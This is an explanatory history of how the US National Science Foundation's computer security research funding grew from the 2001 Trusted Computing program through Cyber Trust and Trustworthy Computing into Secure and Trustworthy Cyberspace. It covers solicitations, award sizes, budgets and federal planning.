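# The Origins of the NSF Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Program

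## How did NSF come to have a computer security program?

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is the main program through which the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds research and education in most fields of science and engineering, pays universities to study computer security and privacy. Around 2022 it had more than 1,000 active awards worth close to $400 million in total, according to *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023). Since December 2024 NSF has called the program Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0, though the list of acronyms in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still uses the old name. The latest call for proposals, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (NSF 25-515), offers about $60 million a year for some 75 awards. It was still open in late November 2026, and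 NSF's federal grants listing for it (2024) gives January 25, 2027 as the next target date. NSF stopped taking SaTC proposals on security education in July 2025 and now sends those applicants to other programs. It promised an updated call at the time but has not yet published one.

SaTC dates from fiscal year 2012. Before it, NSF ran Trusted Computing (2001), Cyber Trust (2004) and Trustworthy Computing (2008), each replacing the one before.

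### How NSF gives out money

NSF consists of directorates, each covering a group of sciences. Every program in this history began in the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), whose head was called the assistant director. The directorates for social, behavioral and economic sciences (SBE), mathematical and physical sciences (MPS), and STEM education also take part in the present SaTC. Engineering took part in the previous round but not in this one, according to *Funding Opportunity* (2024), a notice from the government relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates.

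The directorates were split into divisions, each with a narrower field and a director who usually gave the final approval for a grant, according to Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions*. In December 2025, NSF announced a reorganization that abolishes the divisions. NSF (2026) told computer scientists in a letter that CISE now consists of thematic sections and that its familiar programs remain in place. The programs described here all developed under the divisions.

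Program directors, also called program officers, run the individual programs; the current SaTC call lists sixteen of them. Their work starts with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets the scope, award sizes and rules. NSF numbers solicitations by year. Under the 2001 rules, at least three outside experts reviewed each proposal, by mail or in a panel, and the program officer weighed their advice and recommended for or against funding. The division director had to approve the recommendation, and only a grants officer could commit the money. Two outside reviews are now enough, according to a news digest for researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

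The US government's fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so proposals due in December 2001 competed for money from fiscal year 2002. A solicitation gives only an anticipated sum because Congress has to appropriate the money first. Congress can appropriate a very different amount from what an administration proposes. For fiscal year 2026, NSF requested $3.9 billion and received $8.75 billion. Its request for 2027 would cut CISE from $933 million in 2025 to $346 million and give no money to SBE, one of SaTC's partners.

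### A field without a sponsor

NSF funded work on security long before it had a program for it. NSF's *Cybersecurity*, a page on the agency's past support for the field, traces that support to the 1970s, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman developed public-key encryption with NSF funding. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the receiver, who holds the matching private key, can decrypt it. By 2001 several of CISE's networking programs also dealt with Internet security, but security had no budget of its own. Carl Landwehr, the computer scientist who later ran the Trusted Computing program, describes it as NSF's first direct move into what people now call cybersecurity, apart from some cryptography.

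William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the House Science Committee in October 2001 that "there has never been a funding agency that believed it was responsible" for basic research on computer and network security, as quoted in Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say*. Wulf thought the government had funded short-term fixes, which failed to attract the best researchers, and that the field had made very little progress as a result. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University added that industry money was a poor substitute because companies keep the results to themselves and academics need to publish. Nobody knew how much was being spent, but Terry Benzel of the software company Network Associates wanted spending increased about tenfold.

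Wulf thought a commitment long enough to draw serious scientists into the field mattered more than the sum, and said the field might not be able to spend $100 million if it got it that day. All of these witnesses were asking for money for their own field, and it is hard to check what an agency "believes" about its responsibilities. But Wulf is unlikely to have volunteered this doubt about spending if he only wanted a bigger budget, and Landwehr's description of NSF before 2001 fits the complaint.

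### Trusted Computing

At about the time Wulf testified, NSF was inviting proposals for a program of this kind, called Trusted Computing. According to Landwehr's first-hand account, Kamal Abdali and Helen Gill organized and championed the program under Růžena Bajcsy, then the assistant director for CISE, and wrote and released the announcement. Landwehr joined NSF as a program director in the fall of 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, and says he only had to encourage submissions and organize the reviews.

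The program was probably not a response to the September 11 attacks, despite the timing. NSF's announcement, *Trusted Computing (TC)* (NSF 01-160), has a deadline of December 5, 2001 but no date of issue, and it does not mention September 11. NSF was concerned about attacks on Internet and e-commerce sites, including denial of service (making a site unavailable to its users). People with modest skills had mounted such attacks with little more than a personal computer and a connection. NSF also planned to repeat the competition every December with about the same funding, which suggests that the program was not an emergency measure.

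The document's number, 01-160, also helps date the planning. NSF's numbers now follow the fiscal year: NSF 25-515 came out in December 2024, two months into fiscal year 2025. If NSF used the same system in 2001, the document got its number before October 1 of that year, less than three weeks after the attacks. Abdali and Gill could hardly have conceived, organized and written up a new program in that time. This evidence is indirect, because NSF may have numbered documents differently in 2001 and the number doesn't give the release date. But together with Landwehr's account, in which the program already had its champions and its announcement, it makes planning before the attacks much more likely. Whether the attacks then changed the budget or brought in more proposals is an open question.

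NSF had expected to spend $4 million to $6 million in fiscal year 2002 on 20 to 25 awards, each lasting two to five years. Landwehr recalls around 140 proposals, of which NSF funded about 37 with a budget of just under $5 million. That was about 50% more awards than the top of the expected range, and a success rate of about 26%. By comparison, NSF estimates that 18% of research grant proposals across the whole agency succeeded in fiscal year 2025.

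The awards must therefore have been small. Spread over 37 awards, $5 million comes to about $135,000 each. NSF had announced $80,000 to $150,000 per year for projects with one or two investigators, and $100,000 to $500,000 per year for larger teams. Even at $80,000 per year, 37 two-year awards would have cost $5.9 million, more than Landwehr says the program had. The $5 million therefore probably covered a single year's payments, mostly to small projects. This is a rough inference, because Landwehr does not specify the period covered and the figures are round ones given two decades later.

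The first competition bears on Wulf's doubt about the $100 million. Funding all 140 proposals at the same average would have cost about $19 million. Some researchers surely didn't apply because so little money was available, and those who did may have scaled back their plans. Even so, the competition gives no sign of a large community held back only by lack of money. NSF's announcement also made it a goal of the program to educate a new generation of researchers and specialists, because the workforce was in short supply.

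### Security as one part of trustworthiness

Despite its name, the program's central idea was trustworthiness. In NSF 01-160, the agency treated security, privacy, safety and reliability as aspects of an information system's trustworthiness. It listed these four as examples, using "such as", and elsewhere included correctness, availability and fault tolerance.

NSF did not fund security alone because, in its view, the means of achieving security interact with the means of achieving performance, reliability and safety. For example, a hospital system that locks users out after three wrong passwords is better at resisting guessing, but it is also more dangerous for a patient whose nurse has mistyped. A researcher who studies only the lock's effect on security will miss that danger and count the lock as a success.

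Trustworthiness is a property of a whole system, so improving one component does not determine how the system will behave. Developers patch systems together from old and new components, and because of the economics of the software market, few of those components are developed and tested rigorously enough to support strong claims about what they will do.

The archived web page for NSF's *Trusted Computing (TC)* program shows what this meant for applicants. It lists these areas of research:

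- ways to specify, build and test components with measurable assurance that they have the properties their makers state;
- ways to assemble components into systems whose trustworthiness is also known, including ways to get a secure joint computation out of many untrustworthy machines;
- ways to keep a system trustworthy as it changes;
- ways to help people understand and control critical systems;
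- ways to weigh tradeoffs, for example between security and performance;
- techniques for modeling and predicting the trust properties of systems.

None of the six mentions an attack or an attacker. Much of the list would suit a researcher in software engineering or formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) who had never worked on security.

NSF did not keep this breadth throughout the announcement. The program's stated goal was to "discover, develop, and deploy strong security measures and tools", which leaves out the other qualities. The two passages are compatible if trustworthiness is read as the background and security as the main focus, and NSF did write that researchers had to understand the needs of security within the wider context. Applicants could still read the call as either broad or mainly about security.

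NSF relied on *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 National Academy of Sciences study and the only one the announcement cites by name, to describe the problem. NSF credited it with documenting that security, once chiefly a concern of national security professionals, now affected the privacy, physical safety and economic well-being of ordinary citizens, as well as the information of government and industry. That was a good argument for a civilian science agency to get involved, because a problem that affected everyone was a proper subject for open university research. The announcement gives no source for its definition of trustworthiness, and it is unclear from the citation alone how much of that definition also came from the study.

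The program's name has since caused some confusion because the computer industry uses "trusted computing" for something narrower, a family of hardware standards. The best-known product of that effort is the Trusted Platform Module, a piece of hardware meant to reduce the trusted computing base, which is everything in a machine that has to work properly for the machine to be secure. Trent Jaeger of Pennsylvania State University, speaking on the anniversary panel that Landwehr and colleagues transcribed, recalled that in 2000 the base included nearly everything, so an intruder who took over one network-facing program controlled the whole computer. In this sense, a part is "trusted" if the rest of the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. NSF's program was mostly about whether systems deserve trust.

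Microsoft's "Trustworthy Computing" was a separate initiative for the company's own engineers and offered no grants. It began with a memo that Bill Gates sent to the company in 2002, after the first deadline for NSF's program had passed. On the same panel, Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University credited the memo with a new emphasis at Microsoft on building security into products from the start, instead of patching holes after someone broke in. NSF first used the phrase for a program of its own six years after the memo.

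## What did Cyber Trust fund, and how did Trustworthy Computing change it?

Cyber Trust, NSF's second security program, was about six times the size of the first. The solicitation that opened it, *Cyber Trust* (NSF 04-524), offered $30 million for 20 to 40 awards and had its main deadlines in March 2004. The program's first two contacts, Carl Landwehr and Helen Gill, had both worked on Trusted Computing.

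### What the first call asked for

NSF's vision for the program was a society in which networked computers were more predictable and accountable, and less vulnerable to attack and abuse. A well-trained and diverse workforce would build and run these computers, and the public would know how to use them securely and ethically.

Cyber Trust gave a central place to attackers, whom Trusted Computing's list of research areas had not mentioned. NSF wrote that building systems that work in a benign environment is difficult enough, and that building ones that withstand attack is far harder. It wanted research on applications (such as voting and health care), systems software, networks and scientific foundations. Five of the six areas on the Trusted Computing list reappeared under foundations. The sixth, helping people understand and control their systems, became a request for comprehensible security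 interfaces under applications.

Awards came in three sizes:

- single investigators or small groups could get up to $175,000 a year for up to three years, with an expected average of about $150,000;
- teams could get up to $750,000 a year for up to three years;
- centers could get $1 million to $2 million a year for five years.

NSF planned for up to 30 small awards, 10 team awards and 3 centers. Centers had to bring in industrial or other partners, get results into working products, and cover 20% of the cost from other sources.

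Every proposal, whatever its size, had to include education or workforce training. NSF suggested modest efforts, such as having graduate students mentor schools' technical support staff or running a programming contest that rewarded trustworthy code.

The call was also open to law, economics and the study of organizations, eight years before SaTC. NSF "strongly encouraged" projects that included behavioral and social scientists, largely to address economic problems that a better algorithm would not solve. The people who use an insecure system bear the losses, while the people who produce it do not. Good security technology also often goes unused because buyers think it too slow or too much trouble.

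But CISE ran the program alone, and all five program officers named in the call worked there. NSF also asked for work on usability, economics or policy "in combination with technological aspects" of the subject. An economist with a purely economic question would have had trouble fitting that description and would probably have needed a computer scientist as a partner.

### The law behind the money

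NSF made every Cyber Trust award subject to the Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which Congress passed in November 2002. The Act authorized $903 million over five years for research and fellowships at NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing that May. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress appropriated much less. In fiscal year 2005, NSF had about $82 million for all its cybersecurity programs, $46 million below the authorized level.

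*House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Cybersecurity Research and Development* (2003) reports that committee members worried at a May 2003 hearing that the country was still investing too little despite the Act. It also describes NSF as the lead agency for the national effort. NSF issued the Cyber Trust call within about eight months of the hearing. The Act and the pressure to carry it out are the most likely reason for the jump from about $5 million to $30 million, although NSF did not give a reason in the call.

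### The centers and the smaller projects

The first competition funded the Center for Internet Epidemiology and Defenses to study Internet worms and viruses. SDSC's *California Scientists Wage Joint War on Internet Plagues* (2004) reported that the University of California, San Diego and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley received $6.2 million over five years for the center. The two institutions planned to detect, analyze and defend against large-scale attacks. A smaller award gave Cristina Nita-Rotaru of Purdue University $404,000 to enable a communications network for biodefense clinicians to survive attacks, according to Purdue University's *CS Faculty Receive NSF Cyber Trust and ITR Awards* (2004).

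Government Technology's *NSF Awards $36 Million Toward Securing Cyberspace* describes the 2005 round, which had 36 awards and two more centers. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University led ACCURATE, a group of six institutions working on trustworthy voting systems. It planned to study tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography, and it took up the invitation to look beyond technology by including usability and public policy. Bill Sanders of the University of Illinois led TCIP, in which four institutions worked on getting critical information to power grid operators despite attacks and accidents. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security promised to help fund TCIP. Smaller projects dealt with spyware, the authenticity of digital media, parental consent for children's online transactions, and extracting useful information from large databases without exposing individuals.

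Each of the two 2005 centers was to receive about $1.5 million a year for five years. That total of $7.5 million was also the largest award in the round, so the $36 million must cover the whole life of the awards. The centers accounted for about $15 million of that, leaving an average of roughly $620,000 for each of the other 34 projects.

NSF funded an even larger security center, TRUST, led by the University of California, Berkeley, through its separate Science and Technology Centers program. A budget summary from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists the worm, voting and power grid centers, and another called SAFE, as allied with TRUST.

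### A shortage of money or of good proposals?

In July 2004 Peter Freeman, then the head of CISE, said that NSF had received more than 150 proposals for a current computer security solicitation. About a third were scientifically promising, but NSF could afford to fund only a tenth of all the proposals, according to Route Fifty's *Cybsecurity research underfunded, executives say* (2004).

The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC) gave fuller figures in *Cyber Security* (2005), a report to President George W. Bush. PITAC counted 390 proposals to Cyber Trust in fiscal year 2004 and 32 awards totaling $31 million. The success rate was 8%, about a third of the rate for NSF as a whole, though reviewers had judged at least 25% of the proposals worthy of support. Purdue's figures are almost the same, with 33 grants from 400 proposals. Freeman's count is far lower, perhaps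 because he counted each joint project once while others counted a proposal from each university, but his proportions are close to PITAC's.

PITAC concluded that the government was underfunding basic research in civilian cybersecurity, meaning unclassified work on the systems that businesses, universities and the public use. It recommended another $90 million a year for NSF, roughly enough to quadruple Cyber Trust's budget. Funding every worthy proposal would have required about three times as many awards, and PITAC also found that most awards were much smaller than requested.

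William Wulf had doubted in 2001 that the field could spend $100 million at once. By 2004 it probably could have, at least in the judgment of its own reviewers. PITAC reported that the awards came to 6% of the money requested, which puts the total request at around $500 million. If the proposals that reviewers judged worthy were of average size, they totaled roughly $130 million.

Those reviewers and at least one member of the committee, Eugene Spafford, were security researchers, so they had an interest in finding more work worth funding. PITAC estimated that US universities had fewer than 250 active security specialists. NSF limited each person to two proposals, so a group that small would have struggled to write 390, many of them joint efforts. Either the estimate was too low or many applicants came from neighboring fields. PITAC wanted more people to come from those fields, since it set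 a goal of at least doubling the research community by 2010.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, also contributed to the crowding by funding less cybersecurity research at universities. Its funding for this work fell from $20 million to $4 million between fiscal years 2001 and 2004 as it classified more of the research, according to the House Committee on Science. Over about the same period, applications to NSF for all of computer science doubled. PITAC therefore asked NSF not to take the new money from the rest of CISE, where only 16% of proposals were funded.

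The administration accepted PITAC's advice on organization but did not commit to the funding it requested. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in May 2005 that his office was already changing how security research was coordinated, along the lines PITAC had suggested, and was still evaluating the other recommendations. Asked in writing whether future budgets would respond to the funding request, he answered that a substantial increase in a "severely constrained fiscal environment" would mean giving other research lower priority. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, agreed "wholeheartedly" that NSF and the Department of Homeland Security should spend more on commercial cybersecurity research, but said that his own agency had to concentrate on military networks.

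NSF's total appropriation for 2005 was more than $60 million below the previous year's, according to Nextgov's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending* (2005). By Marburger's figures, NSF's funding for cybersecurity research would grow from $57 million in 2004 to $70 million in the president's request for 2006, an increase of $13 million. PITAC had wanted an increase of $90 million. In April 2006 the National Science and Technology Council published its *Federal Plan for Cyber Security and Information Assurance Research and Development*, which it presented partly as a response to PITAC and to the 2002 Act. The plan contains no spending levels. PITAC no longer existed by then, according to Nextgov's *Groundwork for cybersecurity R&D agenda begins* (2006).

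### Four grand challenges

Researchers had also tried to agree on what the field should achieve. In November 2003 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in universities, industry and government, brought 50 experts together at Airlie House in Virginia. Richard DeMillo and Eugene Spafford organized the meeting, and the participants settled on four "grand challenges":

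- end widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks within ten years;
- develop the science and tools to build large systems that critical infrastructure and democratic institutions can trust, even though such systems attract attackers;
- give ordinary users security and privacy that they can understand and manage;
- within ten years, learn to measure and manage the risks of information systems about as rigorously as financial firms manage theirs.

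They put the cost at $400 million to $600 million over ten years, or $40 million to $60 million a year. Cyber Trust first offered $30 million.

Twenty years later, the organizers invited the participants back for a six-week online review. *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* (DeMillo and Spafford, 2025) reports that many thought the field had met none of the challenges. The group had treated mass attacks as a problem that could be solved completely, but defenders have to keep eliminating new threats. The cost estimate was also far too low. Risk measurement has made little progress since then, possibly because risk means different things to a shop, an army and a person at home. Users' control over their own security looks further away than it did in 2003, because they have more devices, and the devices are more complex.

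One version of the challenge on large systems called for a way to count the votes in a national election with 100% accuracy by November 2008. This goal misdescribed the problem, because a US election is thousands of separate contests under different state and local rules. DeMillo and Spafford's harsh verdict is more believable because they set the goals, though they also credit the field with real gains, including widespread encryption and designs that assume some components are already compromised.

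It is unclear how much the meeting influenced funding. DeMillo and Spafford write that the challenges appear to have affected the national research agenda and that the meeting influenced PITAC's report, but that they cannot say exactly how much. Some of the same people were involved throughout, including Spafford, who sat on PITAC. He had also recently joined NSF as a senior adviser when it launched Cyber Trust, according to Government Technology's *NSF Announces $30 Million Program in Cyber Security*. Cyber Trust also funded a voting center and a power grid center, which resemble the challenge on large systems. These links don't show that the meeting shaped the program. Applicants for centers had to send letters of intent by January 23, 2004, about nine weeks after the meeting ended, and much of the call's section on foundations dates from 2001.

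### Cyber Trust before its replacement

NSF changed Cyber Trust considerably before renaming it. For the 2006 competition, NSF's *Cyber Trust (CT)* dropped the center awards and added small exploratory awards for people starting a new line of research. NSF kept the education requirement but wanted the teaching to grow out of the research. It also criticized security practice for dealing mostly with known threats, and asked for work on future ones.

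NSF issued the last Cyber Trust call, *Cyber Trust (CT)* (2007) (NSF 08-521), in December 2007. It offered $34 million for 87 awards in four classes: exploratory (up to $200,000), small (up to $500,000), medium (up to $1.5 million) and large (up to $3 million). NSF now defined cyber trust as security, privacy, dependability, reliability and usability. The cover listed all three of CISE's divisions, and one contact came from the Office of Cyberinfrastructure, NSF's office for scientific computing and networks.

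NSF seems to have expected this version to last, because it announced further competitions planned for every December from 2009, but it held only the one in March 2008.

### Trustworthy Computing

Later in 2008 NSF replaced the call with *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs* (NSF 08-578), which covered three programs of interest to all the CISE divisions: Data-intensive Computing, Network Science and Engineering, and Trustworthy Computing. NSF named Cyber Trust as the predecessor of Trustworthy Computing. The divisions would review the proposals together. At the same time, each division issued a call for its own core programs, and NSF said it wanted to present its computing grants more simply. The change therefore seems to have been part of simplifying CISE's programs more than a judgment on Cyber Trust.

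Trustworthy Computing was by far the largest of the three. It was to get $45 million of the $75 million available in each of fiscal years 2009 and 2010. NSF's *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs* for fiscal year 2010 (NSF 09-558) soon raised that year's figure to $55 million, and the 2011 edition (NSF 10-575) offered up to $70 million.

| Call | Anticipated funding | Expected awards | Largest possible award |
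|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Trust, NSF 04-524 | $30 million | 20 to 40 | $10 million over 5 years |
| Cyber Trust, NSF 08-521 | $34 million (FY2008) | 87 | $3 million over 3 years |
| Trustworthy Computing, NSF 08-578 | $45 million a year (FY2009 and FY2010) | up to 50 a year | $3 million over 5 years |
| Trustworthy Computing, NSF 09-558 | $55 million (FY2010) | up to 60 | $3 million over 5 years |
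| Trustworthy Computing, NSF 10-575 | up to $70 million (FY2011) | up to 60 | $3 million over 5 years |

The anticipated funding doubled between fiscal years 2008 and 2011. PITAC had asked for this kind of growth, but it came years late and fell short of the roughly $120 million its recommendation implied.

Under Trustworthy Computing, NSF dropped the exploratory award class and left the small one unchanged. It lowered the limit for medium projects to $1.2 million and let them run for four years instead of three. Large projects could still receive up to $3 million but could now spread it over five years, so a full-length award at the limit averaged $600,000 a year instead of $1 million. Medium and large proposals had to include a collaboration plan, or NSF would reject them without review. Researchers who wanted funding on the scale of the old centers had to apply to Expeditions in Computing,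 a separate CISE program with awards of up to $10 million.

### What was new and what was only renamed

Cyber Trust had already covered foundations, privacy, usability and future threats, which NSF emphasized in NSF 08-578. The 2007 Cyber Trust call had a section on foundations that included cryptography, discussed conflicts between privacy and accountability, counted usability as part of trust, and encouraged work on "future and skilled adversaries". NSF 08-578 kept the 2007 definition of trustworthiness, which covered reliability, security, privacy and usability, but dropped dependability. Karl Levitt remained the main contact.

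Some of these subjects did get more room. NSF tied privacy to democracy, with voting and free speech as its examples, and asked for ways to resolve conflicts among privacy policies and between privacy and security. It asked how to make computers easy and even enjoyable to use while protecting people from attacks they could not foresee. It also wanted research on attackers whose motives nobody had yet identified. NSF dropped the long lists of topics for applications, systems and networks, and instead encouraged researchers to fit such parts together in new security architectures, which the 2007 call had mentioned more briefly.

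Trustworthy Computing gave education a smaller role than Cyber Trust had, and this was a bigger change than any in the list of research subjects. The Cyber Trust vision had included a trained workforce and an informed public, and the early calls had required every project to contribute to education. The Trustworthy Computing vision was about systems. Proposals "should" offer students a good learning experience and "may" include new teaching materials.

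NSF also changed its definition of trustworthiness, leaving reliability out of the list of properties in the 2010 edition and putting it back in 2011. It described the 2011 changes to the program as "modest", but it had rewritten most of the text. It now asked for a "science of security", constantly shifting defenses that raise an attacker's costs, security tailored to different settings, and incentives to adopt protection and behave responsibly. All four resemble themes in federal research planning at the time.

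NSF had predicted in 2008 that its cross-cutting programs would evolve or disappear into the divisions' core programs. Data-intensive Computing did so in fiscal year 2011, and NSF planned the same for Network Science and Engineering in 2012. It announced no such plan for Trustworthy Computing.

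## How did the program spread beyond computer science in 2012?

NSF replaced Trustworthy Computing with Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace in the fall of 2011, and other parts of the agency joined CISE in running it. They joined in two steps, about a year apart.

NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 12-503) extended the program to SBE, MPS and the Office of Cyberinfrastructure (OCI), with deadlines in January and February 2012. The call dates from October or November 2011, because the Computing Community Consortium (2011) wrote shortly before an NSF webinar on December 2 that NSF had launched it "last month".

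Engineering and the Directorate for Education and Human Resources (EHR) joined the program with NSF's solicitation for fiscal year 2013, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 12-596). NSF issued it in mid-September 2012, according to *New Secure and Trustworthy Computing Solicitation Issued* (Gianchandani, 2012).

Short accounts can leave out this order. For example, CPS-VO's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Principal Investigators' Meeting (2012)*, a web page about a gathering of grant holders that November, describes SaTC as a program of CISE, SBE and EHR. Keith Marzullo, who directed CISE's Division of Computer and Network Systems, gave the full sequence in his slides for the same meeting, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (2012). OCI is missing from later lists of partners because NSF had made it a division of CISE by the time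 of its fiscal year 2014 budget request.

### One program, several entrances

Applicants to the first SaTC call chose one or more of three "perspectives": trustworthy computing systems; social, behavioral and economic science; and transition to practice, which meant turning research results into working tools. They also named the part of NSF that should consider the proposal. Work on computing systems went to the Division of Computer and Network Systems (CNS) in CISE, social science went to the Division of Social and Economic Sciences (SES) in SBE, and transition to practice went to OCI. Applicants who chose several perspectives could name several of these units, listing the most relevant first.

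Each proposal also carried a code in its title. NSF gave the example "TWC SBES: Small: Title", which breaks down as follows:

- "TWC" stands for trustworthy computing systems. It comes first because it is the main perspective, so the applicant would list CNS first.
- "SBES" stands for social, behavioral and economic science, so SES would also consider the proposal.
- "Small" is the size class, with a limit of $500,000 over three years.
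- "Title" is where the project's own name goes.

The order of the prefixes in a project's title showed its main contribution. If a computer scientist and an economist wanted to build a password manager and study what would persuade people to use it, their title would begin with "TWC SBES" if the software was the main contribution, or with "SBES TWC" if the study was, in which case they would also list SES first. "TWC SBES: Medium: Crowdsourcing Security", a project at Indiana University, followed this pattern.

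An economist could now also apply without a computer scientist, using "SBES" alone. Cyber Trust had called for economics only in combination with technology. For the largest class of award, however, social science had to be part of a project on computing systems or transition to practice.

MPS had no perspective or code of its own, and neither did Engineering when it joined. Although MPS was a partner in the program, a mathematician with a new idea in cryptography applied under "TWC", and the proposal went to CNS. Marzullo listed MPS's interests as the theory of cryptographic systems, statistical vulnerabilities and quantum information science. Engineering was interested in computers that control physical equipment, where protecting only the computers and data would not be enough. The first call listed an MPS program officer as a contact but none from SBE, even though SBE had its own perspective.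 NSF added a contact for SBE in September 2012.

Under the September 2012 call, NSF also routed every proposal to CNS, whatever its perspective, and the "SBES" code became "SBE". Reviewers would now expect a proposal that listed "SBE" first to contribute to the theory or methods of the social sciences, while one that listed it second only had to apply them. NSF suggested that computer scientists whose projects merely involved people use "TWC", and that social scientists whose work didn't contribute to security try SBE's regular programs.

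EHR got a separate education track, coded "EDU", which applicants could not combine with any other. So CISE's role as the point of entry grew as the number of partners did. However, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, a chapter of the 2014 budget request, describes the program as managed by a working group of program directors from all the participating directorates.

### Project sizes and the money on offer

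| Class | Largest award | Longest duration | Expected awards, FY2012 | Expected awards, FY2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $500,000 | 3 years | up to 50 | about 51 |
| Medium | $1.2 million | 4 years | up to 12 | about 12 |
| Frontier | $10 million | 5 years | up to 2 | about 2 |
| Education | $300,000 | 2 years | none | about 5 |

Frontier projects replaced Trustworthy Computing's large projects, which were capped at $3 million. They were to be big collaborations between institutions that would bring "high-level visibility to grand challenge research areas". They also brought back awards on the scale of the old Cyber Trust centers. In *Protecting Information in the Digital Age*, the head of CISE, Farnam Jahanian (2011), told two House subcommittees in May 2011 that the four centers would all end that year or the next, and that NSF valued centers for creating visibility around national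 challenges. Given the similar wording, NSF probably meant Frontier projects to replace the centers, though it did not say so in the call. NSF later planned to bring back a $3 million class for fiscal year 2015.

For fiscal year 2012, NSF offered up to $50 million for 64 awards. Two Frontier projects at the $10 million limit would have left $30 million for the other 62 awards, an average of about $484,000 each. That is less than the limit for a small project, and 12 of the 62 were expected to be medium ones. If every expected award had reached its limit, the total would have been $59.4 million.

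The two projects would take at most 40% of a single year's budget. NSF could commit all the money at once through standard grants or pay it in installments through continuing grants. Two $10 million projects paid in five equal installments would take $4 million in the first year, or 8% of the $50 million budget.

NSF offered up to $74.5 million for about 70 awards in fiscal year 2013. This time the expected awards would have totaled $61.4 million if each had been the maximum size. Optional funding for putting results into use may explain part of the difference. NSF had introduced this funding in the first call and now extended it to Frontier projects, offering up to $167,000 for a small project, $400,000 for a medium one and $750,000 for a Frontier project. If every research project had received the maximum optional funding, the total would have risen to about $76 million. NSF probably didn't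 plan on that, since projects with a transition perspective could not request the extra money.

### What NSF actually spent

NSF offered $50 million for 2012, compared with up to $70 million for Trustworthy Computing the year before, but the $70 million was probably a ceiling that the budget never supported. Jahanian put that program's actual funding for fiscal year 2011 at $55 million. NSF had also requested the same amount that year for CISE's part in the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a government-wide effort that President Bush started in 2008.

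CISE's contribution stayed about the same in fiscal year 2012. In February 2012 the administration requested $69 million for CISE's share of SaTC in fiscal year 2013, an increase of 25.5% (Gianchandani, 2012, *The President's FY 2013 Budget*). That implies about $55 million for fiscal year 2012.

Later budget requests show what each directorate spent. The 2012 figures below come from the SaTC chapter of the 2014 request, and the 2013 figures come from NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* in the 2015 request.

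| Part of NSF | Spent in FY2012 | Spent in FY2013 | First SaTC call it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISE, including the former OCI | $58.89 million | $59.00 million | FY2012 |
| EHR | $44.98 million | $41.26 million | FY2013 |
| Engineering | $5.00 million | $3.25 million | FY2013 |
| SBE | $4.00 million | $4.00 million | FY2012 |
| MPS | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | FY2012 |
| Total | $113.37 million | $108.01 million | |

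The totals are about twice what NSF offered in the first call, mainly because NSF used the name SaTC for more than the competition. NSF attributed EHR's share, about 40% of the 2012 total, to its investment in CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, an existing program that pays for students' security degrees in return for government work. EHR's new education track was much smaller, as five awards at the limit would cost $1.5 million. Engineering's $5 million for 2012 also came before it joined the call. NSF first published an estimate for that year in its *FY 2013 Budget Request to Congress* (2012) and noted that the figure covered "directly related activities".

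Excluding EHR and Engineering, the partners in the first call spent $63.39 million, 93% of which came from CISE and the former OCI. OCI probably contributed about $4 million, based on the $59 million budgeted for the two together and the $55 million implied for CISE alone. SBE and MPS together added $4.5 million. The partnership gave social scientists their own route into the program but brought little new money.

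NSF funded 61 proposals from the first call, close to the 64 it had expected. The increase planned for the following year did not happen. NSF started fiscal year 2013 under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level, and CISE spent $59 million instead of the requested $69 million. Together, all the directorates except EHR spent $66.75 million instead of the $74.5 million offered.

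SaTC's total also doesn't measure NSF's spending on security research. Jahanian reported almost $117 million for it in fiscal year 2011, about half of it outside Trustworthy Computing. The SaTC total for 2012 is close to that amount but includes $45 million for education, and some security research continued under other programs.

### Three rounds of federal planning

While NSF was widening the program, the government was trying to agree on a common direction for security research. Jahanian's testimony describes most of this work. The Cyberspace Policy Review, a 2009 White House study, set out ten near-term and fourteen medium-term actions. One near-term action was to develop a research strategy focused on "game-changing" technologies and give researchers better access to data on real security incidents. The medium-term actions included increasing support for research and education, and having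 universities and industry work more closely so that companies would adopt new results quickly.

In 2010 NSF and its partner agencies announced three research themes:

- "Moving target" meant systems that keep changing, so that attacks cost more.
- "Tailored trustworthy spaces" meant computing environments that could adapt to different needs for trust.
- "Cyber economic incentives" meant finding out what would motivate people to adopt secure technology.

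The National Science and Technology Council published *Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a strategic plan for federal security research, in December 2011. NSF summarizes the plan's goals as inducing change, developing scientific foundations, maximizing research impact and accelerating the transition to practice. The plan kept the three earlier themes as part of "inducing change", expanded the incentives theme to cover behavior, and added a fourth theme, "designed-in security", which meant building protection into systems from the start.

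NSF had already used much of this language in the 2011 edition of Trustworthy Computing (NSF 10-575), and Jahanian confirmed that NSF had put the 2010 federal themes into its calls. CISE was still running the program alone, so the themes alone do not explain why NSF brought in other directorates a year later.

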